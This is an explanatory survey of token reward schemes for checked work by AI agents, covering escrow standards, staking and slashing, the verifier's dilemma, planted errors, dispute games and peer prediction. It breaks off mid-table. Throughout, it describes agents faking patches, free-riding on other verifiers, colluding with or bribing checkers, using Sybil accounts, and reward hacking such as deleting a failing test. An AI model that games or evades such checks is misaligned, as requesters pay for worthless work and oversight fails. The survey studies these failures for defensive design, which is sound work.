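# Token rewards for verified work by AI agents: manipulation and free-riding in theory, experiments and deployed networks

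## How a reward scheme for checked work is built

A token reward scheme for checked work is a set of rules under which an AI agent earns digital tokens for work once another agent has approved it. The rules usually run as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and no single party controls. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) describes markets of this sort emerging for debugging, patch generation and security auditing, often without central oversight. Writing good rules for them is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of game theory that works back from a desired outcome to rules under which self-interested participants will produce it.

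### The roles and the path of the money

In an example with illustrative numbers, the owner of a program offers 100 tokens for a patch that fixes a bug. A genuine patch costs 40 tokens to make, mostly in computing. A fake, which looks like a patch but doesn't fix anything, costs nothing. Checking whether a submission is genuine or fake costs 5 tokens.

The owner is the requester. The agent that submits the patch is the contributor, and the patch is its contribution. The agent that earns a fee for checking the patch is the verifier. The contributor is also called a provider, prover or miner, and the verifier an evaluator or validator. Before work starts, the requester locks the 100 tokens in escrow, a deposit that the contract holds until someone authorized releases it.

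*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for jobs between agents on the Ethereum blockchain, describes a minimal scheme. The requester names one verifier and a deadline when creating the job. The contributor submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash (a short digital fingerprint of a file). From then on, only the verifier can release the payment to the contributor or return it to the requester, unless the deadline passes without a verdict, in which case the requester gets a refund. The requester cannot withdraw the money early, which protects a contributor who has started work. There is no dispute step and a rejection is final, so neither side is protected from the verifier. Crapis and colleagues assume the verifier is trustworthy, and advise using reputation records or staking for high-value jobs.

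A stake is a deposit that a participant can lose, and slashing means taking some or all of it. According to a comment in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, a verifier's stake serves three purposes. A minimum stake and a waiting period make throwaway accounts expensive. The threat of slashing makes a bad verdict unprofitable, provided the verifier would lose more than it could gain from corruption. Drawing the verifier at random, weighted by stake, keeps the requester from picking a friend.

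Ethereum has the best-known working example. Its validators, who check new blocks of transactions, deposit ether, the network's currency. According to the network's documentation, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator with 32 ether that breaks a slashing rule loses about 0.008 ether at once and leaves the network over 36 days. A second penalty comes halfway through that period and grows with the total stake slashed around the same time, so a lone offender loses little, but validators that attack together can lose their whole deposits.

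### Hidden effort, and the game it creates

The requester needs a check because it sees the file but not the effort behind it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models a marketplace in which an agent can return an approximation that takes less computation than the work it agreed to do, and the client cannot detect the swap without verification. Economists call this moral hazard. In the patch example, a contributor nets 60 tokens by doing the work honestly and 100 by faking it undetected.

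Hiring a verifier shifts the problem to the verifier, whose effort is also hidden. Suppose the verifier receives a flat fee *f* whatever its verdict, and its checks are always correct. The gains are as follows, with the contributor's first and the verifier's second.

| | Verifier checks | Verifier approves without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Honest patch | 60; *f* − 5 | 60; *f* |
| Fake patch | 0; *f* − 5 | 100; *f* |

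A *dominant strategy* is one that does best whatever the others do. Approving without looking is dominant for this verifier because it saves 5 tokens in both rows. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only their own. "Fake the patch, approve it unseen" is an equilibrium here, and the requester pays for a fake patch. The obvious fix is to tie the fee to the quality of the verdict, but this runs into the verifier's dilemma: if the scheme deters all cheating, checking finds nothing, so a verifier has no reason to check.

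A scheme is *incentive compatible* when honesty is each participant's best choice. In the example, the scheme is incentive compatible for contributors when the check is certain and flawless (60 against 0), but not for verifiers paid a flat fee. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK*, a survey of payment systems for agents, that a claim of incentive compatibility is meaningful only relative to a stated solution concept. In the strong version, honesty is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. The weak version requires only that honesty be an equilibrium, so that it is the best choice as long as the others are honest, and a second equilibrium may exist in which everyone is lazy.

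*Individual rationality* means that contributors do at least as well by taking part as by staying away. At a price of 30, an honest contributor would lose 10 on every patch, and only fakers would accept the offer. Penalties can also make honest work unprofitable. If contributors must stake 500 tokens, which they lose when a patch is rejected, and the verifier wrongly rejects one honest patch in ten, the expected gain is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 540, which is zero. A heavy stake combined with an unreliable check drives out honest contributors.

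The remaining terms name ways of beating the scheme.

- *Free-riding* is collecting a reward while leaving the costly work to others. Of two verifiers on the same patch, one copies the other's verdict and saves 5 tokens.
- *Collusion* is coordination that raises the participants' rewards and defeats the check. The contributor fakes the patch and hands the verifier 30 tokens for approving it, which leaves the contributor 70, more than honesty pays. An equilibrium by itself is no defence, because the definition only considers one participant changing course at a time.
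- *Sybil identities* are several accounts run by one actor who poses as independent participants. The contributor also owns the three accounts that vote on its patch.
- *Reward hacking* is raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The patch deletes the failing test and leaves the bug in place.

### Three degrees of checkability

Five tokens for a check is more than enough for some kinds of work and far too little for others. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first drafted *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard for agents that need to vet one another. A later version lists very different methods of checking: cryptographic proofs, secure hardware that certifies what ran on it, staked verifiers who re-run the job, and trusted judges.

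Software can check some kinds of work, such as a formal mathematical proof or a sorted list, far faster than anyone could produce them. The verifier can then be a program, and the remaining problem is who controls approval. Sun and colleagues ran the ERC-8183 escrow on simple file-hashing jobs, in test cases that deliberately included wrongful approvals and wrongly withheld ones. When the holder of the verifier's account decided alone, the escrow paid for all 12 faulty submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. When a program did the check and contributors could call it themselves, the escrow paid for all of the correct submissions and none of the faulty ones. This result depends on the program testing the right thing, since a software patch can pass every test and still be wrong in ways the tests don't cover.

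Other work has a definite answer, but a verifier can check it only by doing the job again. If the owner wants proof that the patch speeds up a week-long computation, somebody has to run the computation. Re-running every job would roughly double the bill, so designers re-run a sample or wait for a complaint. In AgentChain, as its builders describe it in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, the worker locks collateral and anyone watching can dispute the result for a limited time.

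The quality of some work is a matter of judgement that no procedure can settle, such as whether a patch is readable and fits the rest of the program. Sun and colleagues had 14 language models judge 120 answers to users' requests. People had already rated the answers for helpfulness; 48 met the bar for payment and 72 fell below it. A small model, Qwen3.5 2B, approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and withheld approval from 4 of the 48 good ones. The larger Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 poor answers and withheld approval from 19 good ones. The stricter verifier saved the requester money partly at the expense of honest contributors. Peer prediction tries to avoid the need for a reference answer by paying verifiers according to how their reports relate statistically to one another.

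Much of what people want from agents is hard to verify. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how each step in blockchain automation, from fixed scripts to language-model agents, let the software do more but made it harder to verify. Long chains of subcontractors add more to check. If agent A hires B and B hires C, the scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires A to verify B's own work and also that B properly verified C's.

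### What is particular to AI agents

Most of this would also apply to human freelancers, but copying an agent costs little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That alone does not show fraud, since one person may openly run many agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of abuse in ERC-8004's public reputation records. They studied records on three blockchains up to May 2026 and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated Sybil accounts. The median cost of manipulating a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent to five and a half cents. At those prices, any rule that counts accounts is vulnerable to manipulation, which is why many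 schemes count stake instead.

Agents also make the same errors, even when their owners have never been in contact. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a separate kind of AI judge.

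Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding verifiers to a panel. If *n* verifiers have the same error rate and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, Sun and colleagues put the panel's effective size at *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Nine verifiers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more at that correlation never brings the figure above 2. In a small test, they paired Qwen3.5 9B with a Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, and required both to approve. Gemma also approved 17 of Qwen's 19 wrong approvals, and the other two were blocked only because Gemma returned no usable vote.

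Finally, agents adapt to what is rewarded. Developers train language models by reinforcing outputs that score well, and an operator in a market that pays for work can try many prompts and models and keep the ones that earn the most. Neither process distinguishes a better patch from one that is only better at passing the check.

### What a token adds to ordinary money

Paying in tokens, rather than in dollars through a bank, makes the payment programmable. A contract can hold the escrow, pay on a verdict and slash a stake without a court or a billing department, between parties who may not know each other's names. A scheme with its own token can also issue more of it. eth2book's *Part 2*, from an online handbook to Ethereum, distinguishes new issue from existing coins in the network's older design, where block rewards were newly created and transaction fees were paid in coins already in circulation.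 New tokens can subsidize contributors and verifiers before there are any customers, at the expense of existing holders, whose share shrinks. But a payment in new tokens doesn't imply that a requester thought the work worth buying. Bittensor, a network whose validators score the work of miners, relies heavily on newly issued tokens.

Paying in a token does not make it easier to tell whether work is good. Eigen Labs, in a post promoting its own token, distinguishes faults that can be proved mathematically, faults that all reasonable observers would recognise but a contract cannot establish, and matters of taste. A contract can slash an offender's stake for the first kind. For the second, the company proposes that challengers create a rival version of the token in which the offenders hold nothing, and that users decide which version to value. The proposal does not cover matters of taste.

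Ethereum slashes validators only for offences that can be proved. As eth2book's *Slashing* explains, each offence involves a validator contradicting something it signed earlier, so two signed messages are enough evidence. Benjamin Edgington, who wrote the handbook, traced all but one of the slashings to operators who ran the same keys on two machines, probably by mistake. That record is weak evidence of how slashing would work for a badly written patch. ERC-8004 has a registry for verifiers' findings that stores a score from 0 to 100, but it leaves penalties to other protocols. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of that registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

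### Proofs, experiments and records

Evidence on whether such schemes work comes from game theory, experiments and deployed networks. Game-theoretic proofs cover every strategy the model allows, including ones nobody has tried, but they apply to a real scheme only as far as their assumptions hold. The panel formula above, for instance, requires a common error rate and a correlation that the operator of a live scheme would first have to measure.

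Controlled experiments can provide the ground truth that requesters lack, meaning the quality that a fully reliable check would find in a contribution. In *Diagon* (2026), a test market of language-model agents, the agent that posted a job decided afterwards how much to pay, from half the winning bid to all of it. The researchers had an objective verdict on the work, so they could count how often a poster paid less than 95% of the bid for work that deserved approval. Such an experiment can show that a rule changes behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of what happens once agents have months and real money to spend looking for a way round the rule.

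Deployed schemes involve real money and real adversaries, but their records mostly don't show whether the work was good. Sun and colleagues passed their models' verdicts on the 120 answers through a working escrow, and all 3,840 settlements followed the verdict, whether or not it was correct. They also prove that when a record holds only a reference to the work and an approval, the same record can accompany a sound patch or a worthless one. Blockchain data can therefore reveal copied votes, cloned accounts and who received the tokens, but estimating how much of the paid work was good requires other evidence.

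## Theory: deposits, random checks and disputes over results

Checking every contribution costs too much, so most designs check only a random sample, or only contributions that someone disputes, and anyone caught cheating loses a deposit. It is fairly easy to deter contributors from cheating this way, but the main difficulty is getting verifiers to do the checks.

### How many checks a deposit replaces

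In the patch example, an honest contributor receives a reward *R* of 100 tokens and spends *C* = 40 on the work. Suppose it must also lock a deposit *D*, and a reliable verifier checks each patch with probability *q*. A contributor caught with a fake loses both the reward and the deposit. Honest work earns *R* − *C*. A fake earns *R* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *D* with probability *q*, which averages *R* − *q*(*R* + *D*). Honesty pays at least as well as faking if

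*C* ≤ *q*(*R* + *D*).

With no deposit, the verifier must check 40% of patches (40/100). With a deposit of 300 it must check 10% (40/400), and with a deposit of 3,900 only 1% (40/4,000). The owner of a locked deposit loses some interest, while each check takes work, so on this formula alone a designer would require very large deposits and check almost nothing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, note that an infinite penalty would make the problem trivial, but nobody can deposit an infinite number of tokens.

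The practical limits are much lower. An agent that owns 200 tokens cannot post a deposit of 300, however good its patches are, and an agent with 50 jobs open at once would have to lock 15,000. Large deposits therefore favour contributors who hold more tokens over those who do better work.

Checks can also be wrong. Suppose a check catches a fake with probability *b* and wrongly fails an honest patch with probability *a*. The condition becomes *C* ≤ *q*(*b* − *a*)(*R* + *D*). With *b* = 90% and *a* = 10%, the verifier must check 12.5% of patches at a deposit of 300, and wrongful slashing costs an honest contributor 5 tokens per patch on average. A larger deposit with correspondingly fewer checks leaves that average unchanged but makes the losses rarer and bigger. An honest contributor loses 400 tokens once in 80 patches at a deposit of 300, and 5,000 tokens once in 1,000 patches at a deposit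 of 4,900. The larger loss could ruin a small operator.

If a check is very noisy, the penalties needed to deter faking take most of the profit from honest work. The larger Qwen model that Sun and colleagues tested rejected about 40% of good answers. At its error rates, the smallest penalty that deters faking would cost an honest contributor about 47 of its 60 tokens of profit. If a check fails good and bad work equally often, no deposit will deter faking.

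Sampling also works inside a single long job. Zhao and colleagues split the training of a model into stages and have the contributor record a fingerprint of the model after each one. A verifier then picks some stages at random and re-runs them. Their theorems give a number of checked stages that is enough to guarantee honesty. With 1,000 stages, a reward of twice the training cost, no race between contributors, and an even chance that re-running a faked stage exposes it, that number is 31 without a deposit and 2 with a deposit equal to the reward. These numbers are cautious, since one checked stage was enough in their experiments on two small image-recognition tasks when contributors did not race. Re-running 50 stages took one verifier 6.1% of the training time, or about 30% in total for the five verifiers in the design.

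Zhao and colleagues call this property *incentive security*: cheating to save computing costs is unprofitable. This is a weaker guarantee than catching every cheat. By their formula, a saboteur who corrupts 20 of the 1,000 stages could get past one verifier's 50-stage check about 60% of the time. A deposit sized to the reward won't deter someone who gains far more than the reward from a corrupted model.

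### Why verifiers stop checking when everyone is honest

The deterrence condition takes the checking rate as given, but someone has to be willing to check. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the verifier's dilemma as a theorem about *pure* equilibria, in which no participant randomizes between actions. They assume that a verifier can report only "success" or "fail", that an honest contribution always passes, and that checking costs something. Under these conditions, no payment rule has a pure equilibrium in which both the contributor and the verifiers are honest.

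To prove this, suppose such an equilibrium existed. Because the contributor is honest, a verifier that checks will always find and report "success". If it reported "success" without checking, every report, and therefore every payment, would stay the same, but the verifier would save the cost of the check. It would therefore gain by not checking, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

Larger penalties for wrong approvals don't help, because when contributors are honest, no approval is wrong and nobody pays the penalty. Adding verifiers doesn't help either, since each faces the same choice. A designer has to break one of the three conditions by making checking almost effortless, as it is for a formal proof, by asking verifiers for more than a yes or no, or by arranging for some contributions to fail even though contributors are honest.

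If the designer does none of this, a *mixed* equilibrium can still exist, in which each side randomizes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. Suppose the verifier keeps its flat fee and earns a bonus of 200 tokens for each fake it catches. A check costs 5 tokens, so checking breaks even when 5/200 = 2.5% of patches are fake. With a deposit of 300 tokens, the contributor breaks even on faking when the verifier checks 10% of patches. In equilibrium, contributors fake 2.5% of patches and verifiers check 10%, so the requester pays for the unchecked fakes, which make up 2.25% of all patches.

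A natural response is to raise the deposit. With the bonus held at 200, the results are as follows.

| Deposit | Patches checked | Patches faked | Fakes the requester pays for (share of all patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| 700 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.38% |
| 3,900 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.48% |

Raising the contributor's deposit reduces checking but doesn't change how often contributors fake work. In equilibrium, the faking rate is the one at which the verifier does equally well by checking or not checking, and the deposit doesn't affect the verifier's payoffs. Contributors with more to lose break even between faking and honest work at a lower checking rate, so verifiers check less and slightly more fakes get through. To reduce faking, the designer has to make checking cheaper or raise the verifier's bonus. A bonus of 400 halves the faking rate to 1.25%,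 but no finite bonus brings it to zero. A higher deposit does reduce faking if the scheme uses it to fund a higher bonus.

In *opML*, Conway, So and colleagues (2024) find the same pattern in their scheme for running machine-learning models on behalf of a blockchain. In their equilibrium, contributors cheat at a rate of *C*/(*R* + *L*), where *C* here is the cost of re-running the computation, *R* is the reward for a successful challenge and *L* is the verifier's loss when a wrong result gets through. The contributor's stake affects only how often the verifier checks. They add that if a contributor cheats slightly less often than this rate, a rational verifier will never check, so the contributor will never be caught.

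Real markets probably won't settle at these exact rates, since neither side can observe the other's, but the basic problem doesn't depend on them. Zhao and colleagues show that in their training scheme, for any fixed bonus, there is a level of cheating low enough that the verifier does best by approving work without checking it. They also find that when many contributors fake a tenth of their stages, a verifier can spot most of them by re-running 20 or 30 stages, so it has little reason to re-run the full 50.

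### Planted errors

The scheme can plant fake patches itself. If 2.5% of the patches in a verifier's queue are planted fakes and the verifier earns 200 tokens for each one it catches, the bonuses cover the 5-token cost of a check on average. A slightly higher share makes checking profitable even if every real contributor is honest. The mixed equilibrium has the same 2.5% rate of fakes, but here the scheme can identify the ones it planted and never delivers them to the requester.

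A bonus alone is not enough, because a verifier that rejected everything would collect it without checking anything. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) solves this with a contract that makes the monitor responsible for the accuracy of its reports. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. Ann sometimes secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to know which answer will get him paid.

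Rahman's formula sets each payment in inverse proportion to how often a correct verdict would earn it. If 2.5% of the patches are planted fakes, the verifier gets 5/0.025 = 200 tokens for rejecting a planted fake, 5/0.975 = 5.13 for approving a genuine patch, and nothing for a wrong verdict. Always approving earns 5 tokens on average, and so does always rejecting. Checking earns 10 and costs 5, so it also nets 5, and slightly higher payments make it the best choice. The requester pays twice what the check costs, unless it recovers the difference by charging verifiers to take part.

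The formula also limits how rare planted errors can be, because the payment for catching one grows as they become rarer. At one in 1,000, it rises to 5,000 tokens. Rahman calls the result *virtual enforcement*. With ever larger payments, the owner can get as close as she likes to a firm where everyone works and nobody monitors, but she can never reach it. The working paper's examples include airport inspectors who see images of bombs superimposed on their screens, and image-checking jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk that include pictures of known quality. These examples show that organisations use such tests, but not how much the tests improve inspection.

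Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, built planted errors into TrueBit, a design for outsourcing computations too large for Ethereum to run itself. They did not want to trust anyone to plant the errors, so contributors do it by lottery. A contributor prepares a correct and an incorrect result and commits to a fingerprint of each. The next block and a secret number that the contributor committed to earlier then determine which result it must present. In about one task in 1,000, it must present the incorrect one. Verifiers learn whether an error was planted only after the deadline for challenges, and those who challenged a planted error share a jackpot. The contributor then reveals the correct result, so the requester still gets what it paid for.

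Doing without a trusted party to plant errors is expensive. Re-running a 40-token computation costs another 40 tokens, so with one planted error in 1,000 tasks, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of 40,000 tokens to break even. The verifier will probably have to share the jackpot, because the contributor knows when its own error is planted, and Teutsch and Reitwießner expect it to challenge itself. TrueBit also halves the total jackpot with each additional challenger to discourage anyone from challenging through several accounts. A verifier that shares with the contributor therefore gets a quarter of the full jackpot, which would have to be 160,000 tokens for the verifier to break even. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that requesters would pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost, which is 200 to 2,000 tokens here. If a trusted party instead selected 10% of the patches for checking and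 planted the errors, the bonuses would come to about half a token per patch.

Planted errors also have to stay secret, and Teutsch and Reitwießner call the jackpots TrueBit's "Achilles' heel". In one attack, which they credit to Zack Lawrence, a contributor publishes its secret number early. Verifiers can then work out that the task contains no planted error and stop checking, which lets the contributor submit a wrong result. As a remedy, the system gives half of the contributor's deposit to anyone who reports the leak, destroys the other half, and passes the task to a new contributor. For work such as patches, the planted fakes also have to be convincing, because crude ones would only reward verifiers for catching crude fakes.

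Zhao and colleagues test verifiers without planting wrong work. In their training scheme, the contributor runs a secret random selection of stages, 20% in their experiments, with a different random seed. The training remains valid, but the changed seed leaves a mark that a verifier will notice if it re-runs the stage. There are two kinds of mark, and the verifier must report which it found, earning a reward if it is right and losing twice as much if it is wrong. If the reward is ten times the cost of re-running a stage, their formula guarantees honest checking as long as no more than roughly 3% of contributors cheat. Verifiers must re-run more stages under this scheme, and the guarantee assumes that most of the five verifiers are honest, since their votes decide who was right. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao and colleagues combine planted errors with peer prediction so that verifiers can score one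 another.

The *attention challenge* in opML is another way to test whether verifiers do the work. Before the contributor publishes its result, each verifier hashes the result it computed together with its own account address, and must respond if the hash falls below a threshold. Only a verifier that knows the result can tell whether it has to respond, and one that wrongly stays silent pays a fine. Conway and colleagues prove that verifiers always check, and contributors never cheat, if the probability of having to respond times the fine exceeds the cost of checking. For a model run that costs a tenth of a cent, a fine of about one dollar and a response rate of 0.1% would be enough, and would add about 0.2 cents per request. This is far cheaper than TrueBit's jackpots, but it only works if all honest verifiers compute exactly the same output, so it could not test whether someone had read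 a patch carefully.

### Settling a dispute by finding one wrong step

When someone disputes a result, the scheme needs a way to decide who is right, but a smart contract is too slow to re-run a large computation. Dispute games narrow the disagreement to a very small part of the computation, which the contract can re-run. For example, if a contributor's result depends on a million steps and goes wrong at step 700,000, the game narrows the dispute to that step.

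1. The contributor posts its result and a deposit, and a fixed period for challenges begins.
2. A verifier that has re-run the computation and got a different result posts its own deposit and challenges.
3. The two agree about the starting point and disagree about the end. One of them posts a fingerprint of the computer's complete state at the midpoint, step 500,000, and the other accepts or disputes it. Here they agree, so the error must be in the second half.
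4. They repeat this at step 750,000, where they disagree, then at 625,000, and so on. After 20 rounds a single step is left. Whoever misses a deadline along the way loses.
5. The contract acts as referee. It takes the last state that both sides accept, runs the one disputed step, and sees whose version is right.
6. The contract pays the winner and slashes the loser.

A dishonest party cannot avoid detection by changing its claims later, because each fingerprint is the top of a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes that commits the party to every detail of the state. Whoever posted the fingerprint can later reveal one small piece of the state and prove that it belonged to the original, so the contract needs only the data that the disputed step uses.

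In TrueBit, a challenger that loses a dispute forfeits its deposit, half to the contributor and half to the jackpot fund. If the contributor loses, the requester gets its money back and the challengers receive at most half of the contributor's deposit. The parties can shorten a dispute over a million steps from 20 rounds to three by posting 100 midpoints per round instead of one.

opML adapts the game to neural networks. Its referee can run only a simple virtual computer with at most 4 gigabytes of memory, while the language model that Conway and colleagues used, LLaMA 7B, takes up about 26. They therefore play the game twice. The first round of halving runs on ordinary hardware and finds the disputed operation in the network, and the second finds the disputed instruction within that operation.

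*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, extends this to training. It builds on *refereed delegation*, in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers and calls in a referee only if the results differ. The providers compare saved checkpoints to find the training step where they diverged, then narrow the search to a single operation within that step. The referee re-runs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, the providers have to repeat less than 6% of the training. The main expense is hiring a second provider, which at least doubles the bill. A cryptographic proof that the job ran correctly would cost at least 10,000 times as much as the job itself.

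The referee is guaranteed to accept the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all are dishonest, it exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong result. Conway and colleagues rely on a similar assumption and calculate that if each of ten verifiers has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. This calculation assumes the verifiers are independent, so it doesn't hold for ten accounts with one owner. The honest verifier also has to be diligent. A dispute game can settle an objection with little computation, but a verifier still has to re-run the whole computation to find out whether to object. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider it unrealistic to count on someone doing that without pay, which is why TrueBit has jackpots.

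A dispute game can establish only whether a specified program ran correctly on specified inputs. It can settle whether a patch passed its tests, but not whether the tests were good. If an agent wrote the patch with a company's closed model, a challenger also cannot re-run the model.

### When honest machines disagree

All of these games assume that honest parties get identical results, down to the last bit. This is often false for neural networks, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If the two 4s are added first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and different models of processor split them differently. Two honest agents can therefore end up in a dispute, and the contract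 will slash the one whose hardware rounds differently from the referee's.

Tolerating small differences between results makes cheating easier. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks on an earlier scheme for verifying training, in which cheats hid false training records inside the permitted margin. Most designs therefore try to remove the differences. Fixing the random seed makes deliberate randomness repeatable, such as a language model's choice between likely next words. To prevent rounding differences, opML replaces ordinary decimal arithmetic with a fixed-precision version, at a small loss of accuracy, and uses software that rounds the same way on every machine.

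Verde keeps ordinary arithmetic but forces every machine to add in the same order, so it uses the hardware less fully. For a language model with about a billion parameters, this added 58% to the running time and 67% to the training time on a high-end A100 processor. On a cheaper T4, it added 218% and 374%. For a model with eight billion parameters on a larger A100, running took 98% longer and fine-tuning took 126% longer. The method works only on one processor at a time and at one level of numerical precision, so it cannot yet handle the way developers train large models.

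Disputes also take time. According to *Fortytwo* (2025), which proposes a rival design, the challenge period in opML is typically seven days, too long for most applications. The paper also reports that a service built on opML handled millions of requests without a successful attack. That is weak evidence of security, because an attack that no verifier noticed would not have been counted.

### Copied challenges, nuisance challenges and deals

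Rewards for challenges attract people who want the reward without doing the check. In TrueBit, if challenges were visible, others could infer that an error might be planted and join in for a share of the jackpot. Verifiers therefore submit their challenges sealed, and originally could also send sealed decoys. The halving rule discourages a single owner from challenging through many accounts. A lone challenger who would receive 8,000 tokens with one account would receive only 4,000 in total with two.

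An attacker can also use the halving rule for sabotage. It waits for a planted error, challenges it a hundred times, and wipes out the jackpot for everyone. When honest verifiers give up, it submits a false result of its own. Teutsch and Reitwießner answer that verifiers should pick tasks at random and ignore such attacks. If verifiers do this, there is enough money for six of them per task, and the attacker holds a sixth of the deposits, the chance of catching the false result is over 99%. But they don't prove that this behaviour is in each verifier's interest, and verifiers would have to keep working just after someone has destroyed their pay.

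In opML, a verifier cannot copy another's response to an attention challenge, because the hash includes the verifier's address. But it can still compute its own response from a result that a friend shares, so a whole group could rely on one re-run. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes a remedy for the same problem in TrueBit. Each party mixes a secret into the fingerprints of all its intermediate states and then has to reveal one of them, chosen at random. Someone who borrowed only the final answer would have nothing to reveal. Verde is more exposed because two providers who share a result will agree, so no dispute starts.

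Nuisance challenges are easier to deter, at least when the challenger is only after money. A challenger who makes a false challenge loses the dispute and the deposit. TrueBit requires the deposit to cover the cost of the dispute game, and gives the contributor half of it as compensation. A challenger that profits from delay is harder to deter. In opML, if all but one of *m* verifiers are malicious, they can hold up a correct result for the length of *m* − 1 disputes. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe someone who stands to lose 1,000 ether when a result comes in and can delay it by sacrificing a deposit of 10 ether. They leave the requester to set a large enough deposit, which requires knowing what a delay is worth to others. Verde does not yet penalize a provider for forcing a pointless dispute, because Arun and colleagues leave payments to future work.

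A contributor can also own a challenger's account. If challengers received the whole deposit, such a contributor could fake patches and, whenever it was about to be caught, challenge itself and get its deposit back. TrueBit therefore withholds at least half of the deposit from challengers. In the patch example, the contributor loses 300 and the challenger gains a bonus of 200, so the pair loses only 100. If the contributor's own account claimed the bonus every time, deterrence would require checking 20% of patches instead of 10%.

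In the second kind of deal, the contributor pays a verifier to keep quiet. The contributor would lose 400 tokens from a challenge, including the reward, while the verifier would gain 200. Any payment between those two figures leaves both better off than a dispute. Withholding more of the deposit from challengers makes self-challenges less attractive, but it also lowers the minimum payment needed to keep a verifier quiet. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proves more generally that if guardians monitor one another in a chain, and neighbours can bargain away punishments that leave them jointly worse off, monitoring fails unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

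In TrueBit and opML, anyone who posts a deposit can challenge, so they are not chains of this sort. A contributor would have to pay every verifier that re-ran the computation to stay silent, including some it doesn't know about. With a bonus of 200 tokens and at most 400 to save, it can profit from paying off one verifier but not two. In Verde the client chooses the providers, and if it hires only two, they can collude to get a wrong result accepted. Arun and colleagues say their method needs a pool of providers who are unlikely to collude or share faults, as providers renting from the same data centre might.

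## Theory: paying verifiers by comparing their reports

Dispute games and attention challenges work only when all honest verifiers would reach the same result, but honest verifiers can disagree about whether a patch is readable. For such judgements, the requester can use a *peer prediction* rule, which pays two verifiers of the same patch according to how their verdicts compare. It is hard to make checking pay better than guessing when nobody ever learns which verdicts were right.

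### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, known as *output agreement*, pays two verifiers whenever their verdicts match. *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* (Faltings, 2023) traces the rule's first large-scale use to the ESP game, in which two strangers labelled the same image and scored points for matching labels. The rule works if verifiers expect others to see what they see, but fails when a verifier sees something unusual.

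Suppose 90% of patches are good, each check gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and the two verifiers make mistakes independently. Their verdicts then combine as follows.

| | Second verifier sees a good patch | Second verifier sees a defect |
|---|---|---|
| First verifier sees a good patch | 58% | 16% |
| First verifier sees a defect | 16% | 10% |

The 58%, for instance, consists of good patches that both verifiers judge correctly (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 57.6%) and bad patches that both misjudge (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%).

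A verifier sees a defect in 26% of cases (the bottom row). In 62% of those cases (16/26), the other verifier sees a good patch, because good patches are so common that most alarms are false. The verifier therefore has a 38% chance of matching the other's report if it reports the defect, and a 62% chance if it reports "good".

Once verifiers understand this, they have no reason to check. A verifier that always approves matches an honest peer 74% of the time, while one that checks honestly matches only 68%. If both verifiers always approve, they match every time, earn the maximum, and each save the 5 tokens a check costs.

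### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first solution in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, published in a journal in 2005). Their method treats each report as a forecast of what a peer will report and pays for the forecast's accuracy.

It grades forecasts with a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters get the highest expected score only by stating the probability they believe. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) gives the Brier score as an example. If a forecaster puts the probability of an event at *q*, the score is 1 − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Misstating a belief lowers the score, on average, by the square of the misstatement, so someone who believes 62% and says 78% loses about 0.03.

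In the patch example, the contract would have the share of good patches and the accuracy of checks. From these it can calculate that a verifier that sees a good patch should expect its peer to say "good" with probability 0.78, and that a verifier that sees a defect should expect a "good" report with probability 0.62. The verifier submits only its verdict. The contract converts the verdict into the matching forecast and scores that forecast against the peer's report.

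| Report | Score if the peer reports "good" | Score if the peer reports "defect" |
|---|---|---|
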